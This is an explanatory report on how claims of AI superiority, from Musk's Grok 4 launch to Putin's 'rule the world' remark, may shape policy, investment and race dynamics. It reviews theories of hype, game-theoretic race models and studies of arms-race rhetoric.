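# How hype about AI superiority shapes AI policy, research spending and industry expectations

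## What counts as hype about AI superiority

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing software or proving a theorem. A *superiority claim* is a statement that a company, a country or a machine is ahead of its rivals or of people in AI, or soon will be. Companies say their system is the best, presidents say their country must lead, and executives and researchers say machines will soon outdo people. *Hype* is intense public promotion and attention that raise expectations of a technology, whether or not those expectations prove right.

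These claims have multiplied while governments wrote AI strategies and companies spent heavily on data centres. The claims may have influenced public opinion, law and research funding, or AI may simply have improved and prompted both the claims and the spending. The main difficulty in studying this subject is telling these explanations apart, and loosely defined terms make that harder.

### A company, a country, a machine

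Elon Musk's company xAI presented a new model, Grok 4, in a livestream on the night of 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Musk's claims about the model grew stronger during the evening. He first called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", a few minutes later "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that "better than Ph.D. level".

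Test scores supported part of this. According to The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model*, Grok 4 correctly answered 25.4 percent of a very hard set of questions called Humanity's Last Exam without outside tools, against 21.6 percent for Google's best model and 21 percent for OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 73 points on an index of several tests, three more than either rival had at the time. No index could settle whether the model was better than a Ph.D. in everything, and Musk conceded that it sometimes lacked common sense and had made no scientific discoveries.

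The best-known claim about countries came from Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, at the start of the school year, he spoke to pupils in Yaroslavl in a televised lesson that more than a million children were expected to watch. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes him from the state-funded outlet RT: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The rest of the passage is less well known. GantNews reported that Putin also thought it better if nobody held a monopoly, and promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. The Kremlin's transcript of the opening remarks, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), contains much about outdoing "our competitors all over the world" but does not mention AI, so the evidence for the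 quotation is press reports.

Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he didn't claim that Russia was ahead. His claim about the value of leading is the premise of the *race frame*, the description of AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win.

Claims that machines will surpass people usually come with a date. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Lockwood includes this prediction in a collection of such statements. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) played a clip of Musk saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. Other claims are much narrower. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI says that AI beats the smartest humans at "some of our most challenging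 intellectual competitions" but admits that AI has serious weaknesses elsewhere. Amodei's claim is harder to check because "almost all things" lacks the rules and scoreboard of a contest.

### AGI and superintelligence

Predictions about AI superiority rely mainly on two terms. Artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

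Those definitions are serviceable, but many others are in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves superintelligence for systems that, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), written for Microsoft, requires only performance far beyond the human level. A system slightly better than the best specialist in every field would surpass the best humans but fall well short of the DeepMind paper's threshold, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system was superintelligent.

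In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The same paper argues that the term spread as a marketing and fundraising label before anyone gave it a testable meaning. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that these definitions tend to include the best features of each company's own product. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood. The term has nevertheless been useful for raising expectations, because claims about reaching AGI are hard to prove wrong without a fixed definition.

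### Why a warning is also a claim about capability

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, released an open letter titled *Statement on Superintelligence*. The letter, which now has more than 71,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The reason given in the preamble is that many leading companies aim to build, within the coming decade, systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

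The letter's call to ban superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is possible and the companies might build it, so readers who are persuaded by the letter will also think more highly of what those companies may produce.

Still, calling for a ban on superintelligence requires a weaker claim than raising money for it. Fundraisers need investors to think superintelligence is likely and fairly near, while supporters of a ban need only a chance too large to ignore, because the possible harm is so great. Fortune (2025), reporting on the letter, noted that experts disagree about when superintelligence will come, or whether it will. That disagreement makes it harder to raise money but need not defeat the case for a ban.

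One signatory argued in Asia Times that superintelligence "isn't just hype" and pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. That money is good evidence that the companies are serious but poor evidence that they will succeed, since investors may have invested because they believed the claims in dispute.

Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who co-founded the research group Hype Studies, told Hendrix that people who criticise sensational claims about AI also help to publicise them and take up attention that could have gone to other problems.

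### Fraud, bubbles and forecasts that fail

In ordinary speech, "hype" is an accusation, and some people who study hype use the word that way too. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist associated with Bareis's group, described hype to Hendrix as a tool the powerful use for ideological control. That may well be true of particular campaigns, but defining hype that way would prejudge the question being studied. Under the neutral definition, the launch of Grok 4 was hype, even though some of what xAI promoted that night was true.

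Hype relies on staging and imagery as well as words. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT got hyped, builds on earlier research into these techniques, from iPhone presentations to promotional videos of air taxis. Hype also depends on people who pass the promise along, often without having any product to sell, such as journalists who want clicks and politicians who want to be associated with the future.

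Fraud is narrower than hype because it requires someone to knowingly make a false statement in the hope of gaining from the deception, while hype can be sincere and even accurate. The two overlap in *AI washing*, where a firm exaggerates or invents its AI use or investment.

In a speculative bubble, buyers push an asset's price far above what its earnings could justify, often hoping to resell it, and then the price collapses. Hype contributes to bubbles, but it can also occur without one. A national strategy can be hyped even though nobody can buy shares in it, and high expectations can fade slowly or turn out to be right. Whether AI spending is a bubble therefore depends on earnings and prices, not on the amount of publicity.

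Some mistaken claims about AI are sincere. The Economist's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* recalls that researchers in the mid-1950s hoped to build human-level intelligence in a few years, or a couple of decades at most. That optimism had faded by the 1970s. A second wave of excitement in the 1980s ended the same way, and research funding dried up. The early forecasts were badly wrong, but that isn't evidence of bad faith, and a forecast made among colleagues doesn't promote anything. It becomes hype when someone uses it in a funding bid or a press campaign, even if the wording is the same and the speaker is just as sincere.

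### The Gartner hype cycle

Many people picture hype as the curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, drew in 1995. A breakthrough attracts publicity, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint. Then the surviving products improve, and the technology rises gently to a "plateau of productivity", where ordinary users adopt it. Gartner offers its charts to help clients decide when to adopt a technology. Clients willing to take risks might move early, while more cautious ones might wait for a proper cost-benefit analysis.

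Most technologies do not seem to follow Gartner's hype cycle. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed the charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared three of these (tidal power, solar cells and a method of generating electricity from gasified fuel) with counts of news articles and search requests. They were strongly critical and urged Gartner to base its curve on a mathematical model. Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner chart for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. Mullany thinks people believe it does because they remember the past as tidier than it was, a passage that Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes with approval. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth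 of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

We cannot conclude that AI is heading for a trough just because expectations are high, or that a recovery is due just because they have fallen.

### Separating the words from the advances

Suppose a company builds a much better model and its chief executive loudly announces it. Over the next year, investors and governments put more money into AI. The model may have prompted both the announcement and the spending, in which case spending would have risen even if everyone had ignored the announcement. Timing can't separate the effects of the model and the boast in the case of Grok 4, because both arrived in the same hour.

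Long-term growth in AI spending makes it even harder to tell whether a speech caused an increase. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware for AI grew roughly 2.5 times a year over the last decade. At that rate, spending multiplies about sixfold in two years (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25), so it would have risen sharply after any speech from that decade, even one that had no influence.

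Putin's remark shows how easy it is to assume that an earlier event caused a later one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI out of the laboratories and "to the forefront of international politics". On 10 October 2019 Putin signed a decree, the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), which approved a national strategy and ordered allocations for it in the draft budgets for 2020 to 2030. The dates are compatible with at least three explanations. The remark may have led to the decree. Putin may equally have had such a programme in mind already in 2017, in which case the remark was an early sign of the decision rather than its cause. Or the progress of AI in the two years between may have persuaded the government, with the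 remark playing no part.

Hype and investment may also reinforce each other. Introducing the discussion of hype, Hendrix remarked that the trillions invested in AI both require hype and compound it. *Modeling Hype* simulates a similar loop, in which expectations follow perceived performance, media attention amplifies them, adoption affects how much gets reinvested, and reinvestment improves the technology. In preliminary runs, expectations overshoot, much as they do on Gartner's curve. The simulation shows that such a loop could produce this pattern, but not that one did so in AI, and *Modeling Hype* describes the empirical evidence on hype cycles as mixed. If the loop does exist, asking whether claims or advances caused the spending is partly the wrong question, because a claim could attract the money that pays for the advance it announced. Sociologists call a statement that helps bring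 about what it describes *performative*.

Ideally, a study would vary the claims about AI while the technology stayed the same. Experiments come closest to this. A researcher randomly assigns some readers to see a claim that AI is superior and others to see a neutral text. The technology is the same for both groups, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the text. But the respondents do not write budgets, and any change in their opinions may fade within a week. Ordinary polls can track the opinions of a whole public for years, but they lack random assignment.

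Researchers can use financial data to study the hours after an announcement, when little else has time to happen. They can look for an *abnormal return*, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain. But a product launch contains real news about a product, so the abnormal return may not reflect hype alone. AI washing is especially instructive because the claim had little or nothing behind it.

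For governments, the evidence is slower to arrive and messier. Word counts from speeches, strategies and news reports can show whether the race frame spread and in what order, but not whether it caused any spending. Case studies, from the first national strategies to the call for a slowdown in September 2026, can establish who cited which claim and whether a plan existed before the speech. An early draft is better evidence than a citation, because officials also quote speeches to justify decisions they had already made. Budget records give the amounts and dates, and can rule out a speech as the cause if it came after the decision. Theory helps mainly by identifying who has to commit money before proof is available, because they are the people a promise could sway.

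Comparing old claims with later events also helps separate the influence of the claims from that of the technology. If the claims mostly came true, a government that acted on them was acting on information about AI, and the advances were part of the reason for its decision, even where the claims tipped it. If the claims mostly failed and the money came anyway, it is much harder to argue that the technology alone attracted it.

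## Theories of how public claims shape policy and spending

After a minister promises national leadership in AI, a government may raise its AI budget for several reasons. Officials may believe the promise and feel bound to help fulfil it. They may fear that a rival country is about to pull ahead. They may see the promise as salesmanship but repeat it because it makes the budget easier to defend. Or they may have noticed that AI systems had become useful. Each motive corresponds to a different theory, and the theories predict different outcomes if the minister had made no promise.

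### How a promise becomes a requirement

The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how shared beliefs about a technology's future attract money, people and rules to it. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente surveyed the field in 2006. The field's main mechanism is the *promise-requirement cycle*, which van Lente described in 1993.

The cycle starts with a promise broad enough to interest many people, such as that machines will soon do most office work. Funders and engineers work out what it would take to fulfil the promise and set requirements, such as a model of a certain size or a score on a certain test. Researchers who had said only that something might be possible now have targets that funders can hold them to. The money pays for staff and equipment and lets the work continue for a time without turning a profit. When results arrive, funders compare them with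 the targets. Good results make the next promise more credible, even if it is larger. After poor results, promoters tend to adjust the promise and ask for patience, which funders often grant.

This cycle can continue even when participants have private doubts. A funder may still contribute because others will, and missing out would be a serious loss if they turned out to be right. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers planned their research around the forecast because they expected their competitors to do the same. Their efforts helped it come true, but those efforts would have failed if the doubling had been physically impossible.

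The recent history of language models fits the cycle fairly well. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) notes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a 2020 OpenAI paper suggested larger models perform better. The vague promise of general intelligence now came with a specific requirement for bigger models and the computers to train them. ChatGPT's success then looked like a milestone. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, at the time the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. But the same events also fit a simpler explanation, that investors saw a product that worked and bought a share of it.

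Brown pointed out in 2003 that some people have much better access than others to the information needed to judge a promise. If so, promises should sway ministers and generalist investors more than engineers who know a system's faults, a difference the simpler story gives no reason to expect.

Warnings about threats can also start the cycle. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that attention, resources and rules increasingly go to a theoretical superintelligence, as governments convene taskforces on frontier AI and draft risk templates for hypothetical systems. In van Lente's terms, a warning has become a requirement. But governments would also set up taskforces if the danger were real and growing, so we can't tell from the taskforces whether the warnings were inflated.

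### Deep hype

Most hype is hard to sustain once customers can try the product. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI avoids this problem, and uses the term *deep hype* for exaggerated long-term promises about transforming civilisation that nobody can check now. Four of the uncertainties that protect the promise concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Five more concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

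Each uncertainty gives promoters a way to recover when a forecast date passes, since they can move the date or change the definition of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts AGI with narrowly defined technologies such as insulin, whose promoters find it much harder to recover from a failure because everyone knows what the product was supposed to do. Hopes and fears both help keep attention on AGI, since a technology that might cure every disease or kill everyone is hard to ignore even if it is decades away.

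OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. Belsunces Gonçalves takes this as a sign that the case for AGI rests more on financial speculation than on proven capabilities. The benchmark is testable, but a company could meet it without building anything like a general intelligence, or build one and fail to meet it.

The theory of deep hype predicts that money will keep coming while the promised technology stays out of reach. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", but this part of the theory has become less convincing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that estimated arrival dates have quickly moved closer. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. Some forecasts also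 have fixed dates, which promoters can't leave open indefinitely. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028.

*Deep Hype* is a theoretical paper that draws on statements by AGI's promoters. It explains how someone could sustain the promise of AGI, but it doesn't trace any investor's or official's decision, so it can't show that the promise persuaded them. Belsunces Gonçalves also concedes that AGI has borrowed credibility from the visible progress of generative AI. It is therefore unclear how much of the money was committed because of that borrowed credibility and how much because of the progress itself.

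### Races that begin with a belief

The sociology of expectations is mostly about people who want a technology to succeed. But a government may also spend heavily on a technology it wishes nobody would build, because it thinks a rival is building it.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of running one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration instead. They thought talk of a race also reflected "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

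Talk of an AI arms race could do harm even if no race existed when the talk began. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that the arms race narrative introduces significant new risks. More recently, Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported on a set of Cambridge essays whose contributors think the narrative is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

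*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how claims about AI superiority could fuel an arms race. American companies tell Washington that whoever falls behind in AI will never catch up, and Chinese leaders can hear this too. If they believe it, they have reason to speed up their own programme, or to halt everyone's by disrupting the production of advanced chips. American officials would then take the Chinese response as proof that the companies were right, and respond in turn.

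Werner's examples come mainly from trade. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. This sequence is limited evidence that talk of a race shaped Chinese policy, because China was reacting to export controls that would have hurt its industry even without such talk from Americans. The fund also continued an existing policy, as it was China's third such round of investment in a decade.

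The theory also applies only if the rival starts out undecided. If China had been racing all along, American talk of a race would have been accurate. The evidence here favours the theory. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they think it may feel compelled to try if the race narrative takes hold. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that AI+, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. By these accounts, the race narrative could become self-fulfilling but hadn't yet done so.

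### A two-country example

Game theory shows when talk could start a race and when it couldn't. Two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence or restrain themselves, without seeing the other's decision. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the country making the choice, and they would be the same if its rival were choosing.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
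| **Country restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 1 |

Both countries do best when both hold back, and a country does worst when it holds back while its rival races. Let p be the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. On average, holding back is then worth 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p, and racing is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 3 − 2p. Racing is the better choice when 3 − 2p is greater than 4 − 4p, or when p is greater than 1/2.

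At p = 0.4, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so the country holds back. If a few speeches about the rival's ambitions raise its estimate of p to 0.6, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so it races. If the rival hears similar speeches and makes the same calculation, both race and each gets 1 instead of the 4 it could have had. Each country's fear that the other would race also proves correct. All of this can happen without either country becoming greedier or more reckless, and without any change in the technology.

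If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 4p and restraint is still worth 4 − 4p. Racing is then better by 1 whatever the country believes about its rival, so speeches about the rival's intentions don't affect its choice. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

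Speeches about the prize might still change a government's choice. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, the payoffs depend on the benefits and harms that each country perceives. Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world concerned those benefits, and a government that took it literally might come to value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Warnings about losing can also change the payoffs. If a government becomes convinced that falling behind would mean permanent subjugation, and so values restraint against a racing rival at −3 instead of 0, the break-even point in the original example drops from 1/2 to 1/5. The government that held back at p = 0.4 would now race, even though it thinks its rival no more likely to race than before.

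### Which payoffs the authors assume

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assigns payoffs to its version of the game. Mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint against a racing rival 0. (The paper's table swaps the values for racing alone and a mutual race, which contradicts its description of the game.) With these payoffs, a country should race only if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above 8/9. Raising that estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 would not change its decision, so two governments that accepted these payoffs could hear many alarming speeches and still hold back.

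Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence becomes more dangerous as the expected military advantage grows. The case for racing assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain an advantage big enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. But if that were true, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own government.

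This is a good argument, but its conclusion depends heavily on how large those dangers are. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. The break-even belief here is only 10 percent because racing is only slightly dangerous, whereas in their table racing is nearly as bad as losing.

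Many people in Washington seem to assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes American strategy as resting on the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, and that maximum acceleration is therefore "the only rational play". Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND report with the prisoner's dilemma in its title. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted America to compete fiercely, partly because he thought a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe. If a country could use its lead that way, racing while its rival held back would be worth more than Katzke and Futerman allow.

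If racing is the best choice whatever China does, its advocates shouldn't need to prove that China is racing. Yet they talk about China constantly. Perhaps they think their listeners have payoffs closer to those in the original example, where the best choice depends on the rival's intentions. Or they may talk about China to raise money, an explanation that belongs to a different theory.

Other authors doubt that the prize is so large. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage as a premise that needs its own defence. An essay for Australia's Lowy Institute predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely behind American ones even if the Americans reach superintelligence first. Racing alone would then be worth less and coming second would be less disastrous, both of which raise the break-even point. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan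 horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If a mutual race were so dangerous that it was worth −1 in the original example, a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, so talk about the rival's plans would again be irrelevant.

These payoffs are all the authors' own, and governments may not share any of them. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence of it. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed coming second would be ruinous would be unlikely to do that.

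### Speakers with something to sell

The theory of strategic talk explains public claims by the speaker's interests. A company that warns of a Chinese lead may win contracts or lighter rules, and a politician who promises leadership may win votes. Economists have studied this problem as *cheap talk* since Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled it in 1982. In their model, the listener can learn less from what the speaker says as their interests diverge.

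A sensible listener asks whether the speaker would have made the same claim if it were false. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival is racing at 0.4, and a defence contractor warns that it is. If the contractor would give that warning 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the government should raise its estimate only to about 0.43. An analyst with nothing to gain might also give the warning 90% of the time when it was true, but only 10% of the time when it was false. The analyst's warning should then raise the estimate to about 0.86. With the payoffs in the original example, only the analyst's warning would lead the government to start racing.

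At least one official seems to have reasoned this way. According to Transformer, citing the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

A speaker who gains from being believed can still be sincere. Transformer reports that shortly after publishing his 2024 essay on beating China, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to talk up AI, but people who bet on a forecast usually believe it. Werner likewise finds that the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all.

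Critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funded two of the research groups in Transformer's story. Warnings about AI can also serve the industry, a charge known as *criti-hype*. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

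Even if listeners discount this talk, companies may keep paying for it because many listeners can't tell how much to discount. Officials may also find it useful without believing it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Werner similarly considers competition with China essentially the only effective way to win support from both parties for government spending on AI. A claim could therefore change a budget without changing anyone's mind about AI, by giving people who wanted the money for different reasons something to agree on.

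### Advances that drive both words and money

According to the fundamentals account, real achievements lead executives to boast more and investors to spend more, so spending would be much the same without the boasting.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* attributes technology firms' investment of hundreds of billions partly to the fit with their cloud businesses and partly to tangible demand, since providers report more interest than they can serve. It also cites an OpenAI employee's statement that model prices fell by 99 percent in 18 months, a drop that took solar power almost 40 years. Falling prices don't guarantee rising revenue. After a 99 percent cut, customers must buy a hundred times as much for revenue to stay level, so the argument from demand depends on purchases growing at least that fast.

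The history of the term AGI also supports the fundamentals account. Belsunces Gonçalves traces the term to a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and the grand promises are at least as old, but the multibillion-dollar deals described above came after ChatGPT. If words alone could attract that much money, the deals would probably have come sooner.

Several writers who worry about rhetoric accept part of this account. Werner thinks the rapid development of AI is part of why the industry turned to talk of national competition. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further and writes that this development has itself produced two races, one among companies and one between superpowers.

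The fundamentals account explains the size and timing of investments less well. A company has to order a data centre years before it knows what customers will pay for the computing, so it has to rely on a forecast. That forecast may come from a careful look at past performance or from a chief executive's speech, and the speech affects spending only in the second case.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

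One test is to compare countries that have similar technology and resources but talk about the technology differently. The fundamentals account predicts that they will spend similar amounts. Chinese leaders say much less about AGI than American leaders do, and Chinese laboratories spend far less on it than American ones. Transformer puts the money raised by Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But China also has fewer advanced chips and less capital, which could explain the gap in spending.

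Missed promises test these theories better than kept ones. When a promised system arrives late or disappoints, the fundamentals account predicts that investors will cut back roughly in line with the bad news. The sociology of expectations predicts that promoters will revise the promise and keep much of the money, at least for a while. Deep hype predicts that this will work best where the promise is vaguest, so funding for AGI should survive disappointments that would end a project to build, say, a better translation system.

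The best evidence on self-fulfilling races would come from private records, such as intelligence assessments and cabinet papers. These could show whether leaders raised their estimate of a rival's ambitions after hearing public claims and before approving the money. If the budget rose but the estimates did not change, fear of the rival's plans didn't drive the decision, though fear of losing still might have. If officials privately dismissed a claim and then quoted it in public to defend their spending, strategic talk would be the better explanation.

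The theory of strategic talk also predicts that a speaker's message will change when the speaker's interests do. Transformer's account of the dispute over chip exports fits this prediction. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Both positions could be sincere, so better tests would be companies that changed their opinion after changing their business, or that argued for a policy likely to cost them money.

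Finally, one country could stop and let the other check that it had. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because the data centres needed for superintelligence would be too big to hide. If the rival had been racing out of fear, it should stop too. If it carried on, either it didn't trust the inspection or it had wanted to win all along.

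## Studies of speeches, policy documents and news coverage

Most cabinet papers and intelligence assessments are secret, but speeches, hearings and newspapers are public. Researchers have studied these texts in two main ways. In a *content analysis*, several people answer the same questions about every text in a sample, such as whether it dwells more on benefits or on harms, and then count the answers. In an interpretive study, a researcher reads the texts closely for metaphors and storylines. Content analysis is better for measuring how common a claim is. Close reading can explain a claim's appeal, but a researcher who looks for a particular metaphor will usually find examples of it.

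### How talk of an arms race spread

A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, cites these counts from Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding and argues that the rhetoric escalated between 2017 and 2023. The counts show that the phrase spread, but not whether arms-race talk took up a larger share of AI coverage, because newspapers were also writing much more about AI in general for part of that period.

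The article's own material came from a timeline of arms-race rhetoric at the AI Now Institute, whose researchers have warned that technology companies use such talk to resist regulation. During 2022 and 2023 the article's author, a fellow there, set daily Google alerts for eight topics, skimmed the headlines and picked out relevant stories, mainly American ones. The fellow then read the language closely and found that American commentators often describe the contest as one between civilisations. One journalist traced China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius. An Air Force general argued that American military AI was more ethical than its rivals' because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society".

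It is hard to see how governments could settle a clash of civilisations the way they can settle a dispute over chips. In the two-country game, a government that took this language seriously would think its rival very likely to race. But the sample can't show how common the language was. One of the alerts was for "AI arms race" and several others were for competition between the United States and China, so stories that ignored the race were unlikely to be included.

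Official strategies contain similar language. *Yellow Techno-Peril* draws on Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's 2022 comparison of documents from the United States, China, France and Germany. They found that national AI strategies mostly present AI as a revolution that makes old certainties obsolete. Some strategies describe catching up and others defending a lead, with much the same urgency.

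It is harder to say who started the talk of an AI arms race. According to the AI Now timeline, it came from technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and then spread to politicians and official bodies. Transformer gives more weight to the Chinese State Council's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, which American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. Companies with something to gain promoted the idea of a race early, but they were also responding to a real announcement by a foreign government.

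*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines who used the frame in Congress. In a thematic analysis of the 2023 and 2024 "Oversight of AI" hearings, the researchers sorted statements into recurring assumptions. One of these was "AI nationalism", which industry witnesses frequently appealed to. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against adopting China's regulations.

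By 2025, leading politicians in both US parties described AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that May at which the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper concludes that talk of a race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation. Its quotations support only the weaker claim that people who want less regulation talk this way.

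### Four readings of one chip

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that was competitive with American ones but apparently used a small fraction of the computing power. Politicians in Washington soon called it a "Sputnik moment". In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare what four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the following months, using US government texts, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese platform popular with engineers. They identify the dominant framing in each collection.

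The four groups disagreed even about the hardware. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a reduced-specification chip that Nvidia could sell in China under American export controls. US officials saw the chip as evidence of gaps in the controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get round them and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet treated the H800 as proof that the American blockade had failed and would only push Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu also cheered DeepSeek, but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price, which had just plunged.

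Liu and Widder argue that claims about an AI race reinforce themselves. Governments use the claims to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite these measures as proof that a race is under way, which justifies more of them. Their clearest example is the export controls, which led Nvidia to make a weaker chip. A Chinese laboratory did well with that chip, and American officials took this as a reason for more controls.

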